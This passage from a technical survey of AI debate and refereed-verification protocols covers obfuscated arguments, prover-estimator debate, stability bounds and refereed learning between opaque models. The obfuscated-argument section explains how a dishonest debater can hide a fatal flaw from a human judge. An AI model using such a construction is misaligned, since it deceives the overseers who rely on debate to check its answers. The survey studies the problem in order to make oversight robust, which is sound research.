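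Brown-Cohen and colleagues made that citation in 2025, describing the 2013 journal article as a study of "a similar model". They mentioned it alongside work by Feige and Kilian and a 1981 paper by Chandra and others on arguments between unbounded provers.

The two lines of work therefore both descend from the single-prover protocol of 2008, which Guy Rothblum, a coauthor of the 2011 protocols, helped design. The designers of debate may have known of refereed delegation even though these papers don't cite it, but nothing in the papers shows that they borrowed from it. Halving was old enough for both groups to have taken it from elsewhere.

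## When the honest side cannot find the false step, 2020 to 2025

Every search described so far works only if the honest side can determine the truth at any point the referee asks about. In refereed delegation, the honest server only has to rerun the program to do this, and the cheater's error shows up as a difference between two digests.

The honest server can do this because both servers have the same program, and the client chose it. A cheating server can lie about the program's state at step 500 million, but it can't change which state the referee asks about. In the 2018 debate game, by contrast, one side invents the argument and decides how to split it, so it can choose parts that neither side knows how to check. The refereed games of 1988 to 1997 avoided this difficulty by giving the provers unlimited computing power. Doubly efficient debate avoids it by having the debaters argue about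 a program that both can run in full.

### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* on experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. New rules had dealt with evasive and ambiguous answers, but a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated argument problem.

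They also described how to construct such arguments. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. The subclaim must also support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. After many repetitions, the debater almost certainly has some false subclaims to build on, but neither it nor its opponent knows which ones are false.

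An example with 100 parts uses a 2,048-bit number $N$ that is the product of two secret random primes of equal length. Both debaters can quickly test that $N$ is not prime, but no one knows an efficient way to find its factors on an ordinary computer. The dishonest debater claims that $N$ is prime. It divides the range in which the smaller factor could lie into 100 intervals, each equally likely to contain it, and claims of each one that it contains no factor. Together these subclaims imply that $N$ is prime, and 99 of them are true.

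The honest debater knows that one subclaim is false, but each looks only 1% likely to be the false one, so a random challenge will usually target a true claim. Even if the honest debater guesses right, the dishonest debater can split that interval into another 100. A debater who always found the false interval would factor $N$ after about 154 splits. The chance of doing this by guessing is about one in $10^{308}$.

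The judge can't rely on the honest debater's claim that one of the 100 parts must be false, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a true argument. If the judge checks $k$ of the 100 parts, a true argument always passes, and the false one passes with probability $1 - k/100$, which is still 90% after ten checks. To catch the false argument with probability 95%, the judge has to check 95 parts, or 9,500 out of 10,000 if the debater has split each part into 100 more.

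Barnes and Christiano used a similar example with two intervals, but didn't expect it to cause trouble in practice, because a judge might see that testing for primality is much easier than factoring. They found no such clue in the physics debates. Honest arguments were also long and depended on many claims at once. Two partial examples each had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. To favour the honest side on the final claims, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

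### Where the proof for traces breaks

The proof for trace search requires that the servers agree at the start of the disputed stretch and disagree at its end, and that the honest server always sends the true digest.

In the example with 100 intervals, the debaters disagree about whether $N$ is prime. To continue the search, the judge would need to pick an interval on which they differ, so the honest debater would have to give its own answer for each one. If it gives the likelier answer every time, it accepts all 100 subclaims. The debaters then disagree about the conclusion but not about any subclaim, so the judge has no interval to pick.

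If the honest debater instead rejects one subclaim at random, the dispute moves to a true claim with probability 99%. In that case, the honest debater has to argue that a true claim is false. The final check, which protects an honest server, then counts against the debater because the judge correctly finds the claim true. The second party no longer helps direct the search, which does no better than cut-and-choose, where chance decides which part to examine.

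### Prover-estimator debate

In June 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a protocol in which the honest side doesn't have to find the false part of an argument. One debater, the prover, makes the argument, and the other, the estimator, only states how likely each part is to be true.

The main theorem in the first version was wrong, because it measured the estimator's errors in conditional probabilities, which depend on the truth of other subclaims. Three researchers who later joined as coauthors found the mistake, and the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues released in July 2026 uses each subclaim's overall probability instead. With this correction, a debate runs as follows:

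1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator states the probability $p$ that the right answer is yes. The protocol draws yes or no with this probability. If the draw matches the prover's answer, the prover gets an opening reward of 1.
2. The prover states whether $p$ is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the claim into subclaims. A rule that everyone has accepted in advance determines whether the claim is true, given which subclaims are true.
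3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The protocol draws a truth value for every subclaim from these probabilities and applies the rule. The result $m$ is 1 for true and 0 for false. The prover receives $w(m - p)$ if it called the estimate too low, $w(p - m)$ if it called it too high, and nothing if it called it about right.
5. The prover chooses a subclaim to debate next. The estimator's probability for it becomes the new $p$, and the debaters return to step 2.
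6. When the claims are simple enough, a person judges the chosen one, and this verdict takes the place of $m$.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The weight $w$ grows by a fixed factor each round, so the human verdict counts most.

Suppose the prover claims that $N$ is prime. The estimator runs the primality test and states $p = 0$, so the prover gets no opening reward. When the prover presents its 100 intervals, the estimator states that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be false. Every draw then contains one false subclaim, so $m = 0$. Since $m$ matches $p$, the prover again gets nothing.

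The prover now picks an interval, for which the estimate is 0.99. Suppose, to keep the example short, that a person can check a whole interval. If the prover calls the estimate too low, it gains 0.01 (times the weight) when the subclaim is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. On average it gains

$$0.99 \times 0.01 - 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.$$

The prover also gains nothing on average by claiming that the estimate is too high. To gain, it would need to know more than the estimator about where the factor is.

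### The theorem

An honest prover wins only if its arguments are stable. A way of splitting a claim is $\rho$-stable if small errors in the estimates can't add up to a large error in the result. If the estimator's probability for each subclaim is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the drawn result must be wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. Let the weight grow by the factor $\rho$ in each round, so that the first round counts $\rho$, the second $\rho^2$, and the human verdict after $d$ rounds $\rho^{d+1}$. The theorem then has two parts:

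- **Completeness.** If an honest prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its splits are $\rho$-stable, it earns at least 1 on average, whatever the estimator does.
- **Soundness.** For every strategy of the prover, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average reward to at most $f + \eta$. Here $f$ is the fraction of questions the prover answers correctly, and $\eta$ can be as small as we like if the estimator is large enough.

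A prover that always answers correctly can therefore earn 1, while one that is right 80% of the time earns little more than 0.8 against a good estimator. Soundness holds even if the arguments are unstable and no one can solve the subclaims.

To prove completeness, let the honest prover always name the true direction of the error and always pursue the subclaim with the largest error. Let $e_0$ be the estimator's error on the opening question and $e_t$ its largest error in round $t$. By lying, the estimator gains at most

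$$e_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{d} \rho^t(\rho e_t - e_{t-1}) - \rho^{d+1}e_d = -(\rho - 1)\,e_0.$$

The first term is the part of the opening reward that the prover loses because of the lie. In round $t$, the estimator is penalized for its previous error $e_{t-1}$, but it can reduce that penalty by at most $\rho e_t$ if it distorts its new estimates too. The human verdict then adds a penalty for the last error. Almost all the terms cancel, and the remainder is never positive because $\rho$ is at least 1.

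The soundness proof constructs an estimator step by step, starting with equal probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims. Whenever a test based on the prover's own abilities can tell the estimates from the truth, the construction adjusts them. A standard result about online gradient descent limits the number of adjustments needed. Each adjustment requires the true answers, so nobody can run the procedure. The proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists, and training would have to find one.

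The general bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims and $10^{90}$ for 100. The 100 intervals happen to have a simple winning strategy, but to use the theorem in practice, the prover would have to split claims into only a few parts at a time.

### Arguments that are stable and arguments that are not

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) compares an argument that needs all its parts with one that needs only a majority. Suppose a claim about statistical method holds if most of the 99 papers in a field are correct and support it. If 66 appear to, at least 17 of them would have to be wrong for the claim to fail.

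| Argument | Errors needed to change the result | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 parts must be true | 1 of 100 | 100 |
| Majority of 99 papers, 50 in favour | 1 of 50 | 50 |
| Majority of 99 papers, 66 in favour | 17 of 66 | About 4 |

An example with a true claim, one round of splitting and a growth factor of 4 shows why an honest prover needs stability. The opening reward is 1, the first round counts for 4 and the human verdict counts for 16. A dishonest estimator says the claim is certainly false.

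If the claim has 100 parts that must all be true, the estimator can again state that exactly one is false, with each part equally likely to be the false one. The draw then always comes out false, which matches the estimator's earlier lie. Whichever part the prover chooses, the estimate is 0.99 and the truth is 1, so the prover receives only 16 × 0.01 = 0.16. An honest estimator would have had to give it 1.

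With 66 of the 99 papers in favour, the estimator must make larger errors to hide its lie. To make every draw come out false, it must count at least 17 of the 66 supporting papers as wrong in each one. Its estimates for the 66 papers are then off by at least 26% on average, and the prover can collect about 4.1.

The protocol could raise the growth factor to 100 for the 100-part argument. But the opening reward, which depends on whether the prover answered correctly, would then be only one ten-thousandth of the weight on the human verdict. Detecting the difference in reward between correct and incorrect answers during training would take a huge number of debates.

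*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) argues that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support each claim that a person has to judge. Taking the majority verdict on each claim then removes most errors. But the judge must have grounds to think the evidence is independent, because ten studies that reuse the same faulty data would count as ten pieces of evidence and all fail together.

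### Objections to the stability condition

Barnes praised the proof in a comment on the 2025 summary but doubted that it should change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments much. She wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020, and that its stability requirement rules out proofs and other arguments that need every step to be right. She had always seen the task as distinguishing honest arguments of this type from obfuscated ones. Rejecting every suspicious argument keeps out false claims but also excludes many true ones.

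Brown-Cohen and Irving had acknowledged part of this in the summary, which leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments. They argue that the protocol needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe. If a prover has only unstable arguments for the truth, the protocol doesn't reward it for either the right answer or a wrong one. Irving agreed with Barnes that the problem needs more experiments with people and datasets designed to provoke obfuscation.

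A second defence is that people should distrust fragile arguments anyway. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that scientists who pool many studies often drop them one at a time to see whether the conclusion changes. Chen and colleagues argue similarly for the robustness condition in their single-prover protocol, because human judgement is error-prone and a result that depends on a few answers means little. They suggest rephrasing questions or asking several people.

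This is persuasive for the 99 papers but less so for the lease from doubly efficient debate, which passes if at most 37 of its 1,024 clauses are unfair. If exactly 37 are unfair, a mistake about any of the 987 fair clauses changes the result, so $\rho$ is 987. If only ten are unfair, it takes 28 mistakes to change the result, and $\rho$ falls to about 36. A tenant with a borderline lease still needs an answer. In mathematics, too, a proof can be entirely reliable even though a single false step would make it invalid.

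Another commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the theorem assumes both have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. A stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator can't defend against.

In practice, training may also fail to find the strategies in the theorem. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained language models with one to eight billion weights to play the two roles on reading-comprehension questions. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed. In a sample debate from a larger model, the subclaims drifted from the claims they were meant to support. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, and don't consider the theory refuted. Their models were tiny by 2026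 standards. The debates were also shallow and had no deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment didn't test resistance to obfuscation.

### Can a better protocol do without stability?

In October 2026, Li and colleagues, who include Brown-Cohen, answered this for a broad class of protocols. They first noted that the corrected stability constant equals fractional block sensitivity, a known measure of how easily errors in a function's inputs change its output. This gave them a simpler debate:

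1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states whether each is true.
2. Bob computes the sensitivity of the argument. If it exceeds an agreed limit $\rho$, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that the same computation supplies, and they repeat the process on it.
4. After $d$ rounds, a person judges the last claim. Alice wins if her answer to it is right.

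Bob never has to know which subclaim is false. If Alice's claim is false, each random choice lands on another false answer with probability at least $1/\rho$. For example, if 66 of the 99 papers are in favour and the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be false. Over $d$ rounds, Bob catches Alice with probability at least $1/\rho^d$. For three rounds with 99 subclaims each and $\rho = 4$, that is 1/64, so Bob can catch a false claim with probability 99% in about 300 debates, while the full argument has 970,299 final claims.

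This protocol also has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. It works on each individual question, not just on average, and honesty is the best strategy for both debaters whatever the other does. But an argument with 100 parts that must all be true has $\rho = 100$. Over three rounds, the chance of catching a lie is one in a million, and the argument has a million final claims.

Li and colleagues then proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box and every final claim involves a different question. If each split has sensitivity at least $\rho$, the honest debater and the judge together need on the order of $\rho^d$ queries to tell a true argument from a false one. A better protocol would have to relax the black-box assumption. They suggest that Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice might also help, but they don't have a protocol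 that uses it.

The bound includes the honest debater's queries as well as the judge's, which explains how refereed delegation can handle computations in which every step must be right. A run of $2^{40}$ steps is correct if both halves are correct, so each halving has $\rho = 2$. Forty halvings give $\rho^d = 2^{40}$, which is how much work the honest server does when it runs the program.

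## Choosing between two opaque models with competing provers, 2025

In refereed delegation, an honest server can defend its answer by rerunning the program. Someone who wants to know which of two AI models makes fewer mistakes may have no program to rerun. Suppose a company can license one of two models that predict whether a protein will bind to a piece of DNA 50 letters long. The vendors let the company try the models but keep their code secret, and checking a prediction requires an expensive lab test.

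In October 2025, Canetti and new coauthors proposed in *Refereed Learning* that two competing provers could help with such a choice, provided at least one is honest. The earlier protocols don't apply directly, because they settle disputes about a fully specified, deterministic computation whose input the referee can read in full. Verde can narrow a dispute about a neural network to one operator because all parties have the network's graph, but a referee who sees only a model's outputs may have no trace of the computation to search. The company's question also concerns all $4^{50}$, or $2^{100}$, possible sequences, which are too many to list.

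### What the referee has to achieve

Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the models and $f$ the ground truth. Each input $x$ is a string of $d$ bits and comes up with probability $D(x)$. For yes-or-no predictions, a model's loss $L(h)$ is the probability that it is wrong about an input drawn this way. The referee outputs a bit $\rho$ that names its choice. In an $(\alpha, \eta, \beta)$-refereed learning protocol, whichever prover is honest and whatever the other one does,

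$$\Pr\big[L(h_\rho) \leq \alpha \cdot \min(L(h_0), L(h_1)) + \eta\big] \geq 1 - \beta.$$

With $\alpha = 1.1$ and $\eta = 0$, the referee may pick either model if their losses are 2% and 2.1%, but must pick the first if the losses are 2% and 3%. It must also pick the first if the losses are two and three in a billion, which makes a guarantee with $\eta = 0$ hard to achieve.

The definition also specifies what each party can look up. In the main protocol, every party can run both models on any input and ask for the probability of any input, but only the referee can test the ground truth.

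### Testing only where the models differ

The referee tests the two models only on inputs where their answers differ. When the answers match, both models are right or both are wrong, so testing that input can't show which model is better. If the models give yes-or-no answers, exactly one of them is right on each tested input.

Let $s$ be the probability that the models differ, $a$ the probability that both are wrong, and $q$ the share of the differences on which the better model is wrong. The two losses are then $a + qs$ and $a + (1-q)s$. If the second is more than $1 + \varepsilon$ times the first,

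$$(1 - 2q)s > \varepsilon(a + qs) \geq \varepsilon q s, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q < \frac{1}{2 + \varepsilon}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the better model is wrong on less than 47.6% of the inputs where the two models differ, so it will very probably beat the other on a large enough sample of those inputs. With the constants in *Refereed Learning*, about 32,500 tests keep the chance of a bad choice below 1%. For $\varepsilon = 1$, about 660 are enough. The number of tests doesn't depend on how rarely the models differ.

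The hard part is finding the differences. If the models differ on only three of the $2^{100}$ sequences, the company would have to try about $4 \times 10^{29}$ random sequences, on average, to find one.

### Sampling from a list nobody can write down

The provers find the sequences on which the models differ, and the referee makes sure that they don't leave any out or choose which ones it tests. For example, if the DNA has two letters instead of 50, there are 16 equally likely sequences, numbered 0 to 15. The models differ on 3, 6 and 12. The first model is wrong only on 6 and the second only on 3 and 12, so their losses are 1/16 and 2/16.

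Prover A is honest. Prover B wants the second model to win, so it says that the models differ on only one input, number 6. To check this count, the referee has B split it between the two halves of the range, and A points to a half where B's number is false:

| Range | B's counts for the halves | True counts | A points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 1 and 0 | 2 and 1 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 12–15 |
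| 12–15 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 12–13 |
| 12–13 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 12 |

B has now claimed that the models agree on input 12. The referee runs both models on it, sees that they differ and rejects B's count. The provers then swap roles, and A says there are three differences. B can challenge any half, but all of A's counts are true, so the final check confirms A's claim.

Irving and colleagues used this same halving to count primes. Canetti and coauthors call it certifiable sum, and it works for any total over $2^d$ inputs if the referee can check a single term. Checking each prover's claim takes $d$ rounds and needs no hashing, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can't get a false total accepted.

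The referee now knows there are three differences. It draws a random number from 1 to 3, say 3, and asks both provers for the third input on the list. A says 12, and B says 6. If B were right, there would be two differences below 6. The referee uses halving again and finds only one, so it rejects B's answer. There are two below 12, so it accepts A's answer. The referee can announce its random number because only one input is correct for each number.

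If the inputs aren't equally likely, they can be laid end to end on a line, each with a length equal to its probability. The referee picks a random point on the line, and the provers name the input that covers it. The referee then uses halving to confirm the total length of the inputs before that one. The parties round the probabilities to keep the messages short, and the referee can make the resulting change in the sampling distribution as small as it wants.

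Suppose five draws give the inputs 12, 3, 6, 3 and 12. The referee checks the ground truth on each, finds the first model right four times out of five, and chooses it. With five draws, the referee would choose correctly 79% of the time.

Halving could also add up each model's mistakes directly to give its exact loss. But an honest prover would then need to know the ground truth for every input, whereas sampling requires lab tests only for the drawn inputs.

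### The main theorem

For yes-or-no predictions and any positive $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$, the protocol achieves $\alpha = 1 + \varepsilon$ and $\eta = 0$ at these costs:

- The referee tests the ground truth on $O((1 + 1/\varepsilon^2)\log(1/\beta))$ inputs.
- The referee's running time and the total length of the messages are, up to logarithmic factors, $(1 + 1/\varepsilon^2)\log(1/\beta)$ times a polynomial in $d$.
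- The honest provers never test the ground truth, but they may need time exponential in $d$.

If the provers can also test the ground truth, the referee can leave the tests to them and run only one itself, to settle their first disagreement. In the DNA example with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each prover would run about 32,500 lab tests and the company at most one.

When predictions are numbers, one very large error can outweigh many small ones, so the referee instead draws inputs with probability proportional to $D(x)$ times the distance between the two predictions. If the models are far apart on some input, at least one of them must be far from the truth there, so this sampling finds the large errors. The number of tests is of the same order as before, but the guarantee weakens to $\alpha = 3 + \varepsilon$, which means the chosen model may have slightly more than three times the loss of the other.

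### With one prover or none

If B were the only prover in the small example, it could claim that the models differ only on input 6, and no second prover would point out 3 or 12. According to *Refereed Learning*, a referee with one prover would have to test the ground truth on almost every input to get a comparable guarantee. This can only apply to a referee that can't run both models on every input, because a referee that could would find all the differences alone and need no more lab tests than the protocol above.

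The comparison is easier to quantify if the referee accepts a small additive error $\eta$. Without a prover, it has to test about $1/\eta^2$ random inputs itself. For one prover, Canetti and coauthors adapt a protocol from Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*. The prover tests all these inputs, and the referee secretly knows the right answers for about $1/\eta$ of them. To change the verdict, the prover would have to falsify a share of around $\eta$ of the results, so it would probably be caught. For $\eta$ = 0.1% and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, leaving out constant factors, the costs are:

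| Help | Guarantee | Tests by the referee | Tests by each prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Within $\eta$ | 1,000,000 | – |
| One prover | Within $\eta$ | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Two provers | Within $\eta$ | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Two provers | Within a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$, plus $\eta$ | 1 | 101 |

In the last row, the referee runs both models on about 101,000 random inputs and sends the provers only some of the inputs on which the models differ. The provers in all these protocols are efficient.

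A single prover can't do much better than the second row on a closely related task. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026), a model's owner proves the model's error rate to an auditor. To tell apart rates that differ by $g$, the auditor must evaluate the model on the order of $1/g$ inputs, and the two parties together must evaluate it on the order of $1/g^2$. Their protocol meets both bounds.

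It also works when honest labs get different results, which the single-query method doesn't. That method assumes that a test always gives the same result, but two honest labs might disagree on 0.2% of sequences, or about 65 out of 32,500. If the provers first differ on one of these, the referee may side with the liar and trust it from then on. Couteau and colleagues allow the two parties' evaluations to differ, as long as $g$ is more than twice the average disagreement. At 0.2% disagreement, the auditor could still tell apart error rates that differ by more than 0.4 percentage points.

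### What the referee and the provers can't do without

The referee must be able to choose which inputs it tests. Suppose the models differ on a single input, which comes up with probability $\eta$, and one model is always right. A cheating prover can run the honest prover's program as if the other model were correct. The two provers' claims are then equally consistent, and the referee can't tell which prover is honest until it sees the true answer for that input. If it only receives random inputs with their answers, it needs on the order of $1/\eta$ samples, even if everyone has the models' code. A lab can choose its inputs because it can order any DNA sequence, but a hospital comparing two diagnostic models can only test the patients who arrive, so it would have to accept an additive error.

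A similar argument shows that the referee must be able to look up the probability of an input, and that random draws from the distribution are not enough.

The honest provers' exponential running time is also hard to avoid. To find a single difference between two black boxes, they may have to try on the order of $2^d$ inputs. For the 50-letter sequences, this would take about 40,000 years at a billion billion inputs per second. Having the code doesn't solve the problem, because fast provers could then decide whether any logical formula $\phi$ of a standard type (3-SAT) has a satisfying assignment:

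1. Make two models from the formula, "$\phi$ and $x_1$" and "$\phi$ and not $x_1$".
2. Secretly pick one of them at random as the ground truth.
3. Run the protocol with two honest provers and see whether the referee names the one picked.
4. Repeat this a fixed number of times.

If some assignment satisfies $\phi$, the two models give different outputs on it. The model picked has no loss and the other has some, so the referee must name the one picked at least two thirds of the time. If no assignment satisfies $\phi$, both models always output 0, and the referee can only guess. Most researchers believe that no efficient algorithm decides satisfiability.

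With $\eta = 0$, refereed learning therefore again needs powerful provers like those of 1988, which the 2011 model had replaced with efficient servers. Canetti and coauthors found an exception for models that each depend on only $j$ of the $d$ input bits, if the provers know which ones. The provers then try at most $2^{2j}$ combinations, or about a trillion for $j = 20$, regardless of $d$. For the same $j$, a referee without provers would need on the order of a million ($2^{20}$) steps. When $j$ is proportional to $\log d$, the provers run in polynomial time and still save the referee work.

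### Related work in 2026

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) found very little earlier theory about learning from debates. In its model, two debaters argue about the label of each new input before a verifier whose rules they don't know, and the paper measures success by the number of wrong labels. Refereed learning instead starts with two finished models and only has to choose between them.

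*Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) cites *Refereed Learning* but doesn't assume that any prover is honest. It considers a buyer who can draw a few records from a dataset and a seller who knows its whole distribution. If there are $k$ possible records, the buyer needs on the order of $\sqrt{k}$ samples to verify that all are equally likely, even with more provers. The buyer could simulate the provers by answering as if the data were uniform, so a protocol that needed fewer samples would also give a test that needed fewer samples and no provers, which earlier results rule out.

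Verifying that the data are far from uniform takes only a constant number of samples. The buyer flips a coin and sends the seller either a record from the dataset or a uniformly random one, and the seller has to say which. The seller can do better than chance only if the two distributions differ.

This guessing game implies that one honest prover would remove the $\sqrt{k}$ barrier. If one prover says the data are uniform and another says they are far from it, the buyer plays the game with the second. If "far" means a total variation distance of at least 1/2, an honest prover guesses right at least 75% of the time, while a liar is right only 50% of the time on average. After a hundred rounds, the buyer can tell the two apart with an error below 5%, whether there are a thousand possible records or a billion.
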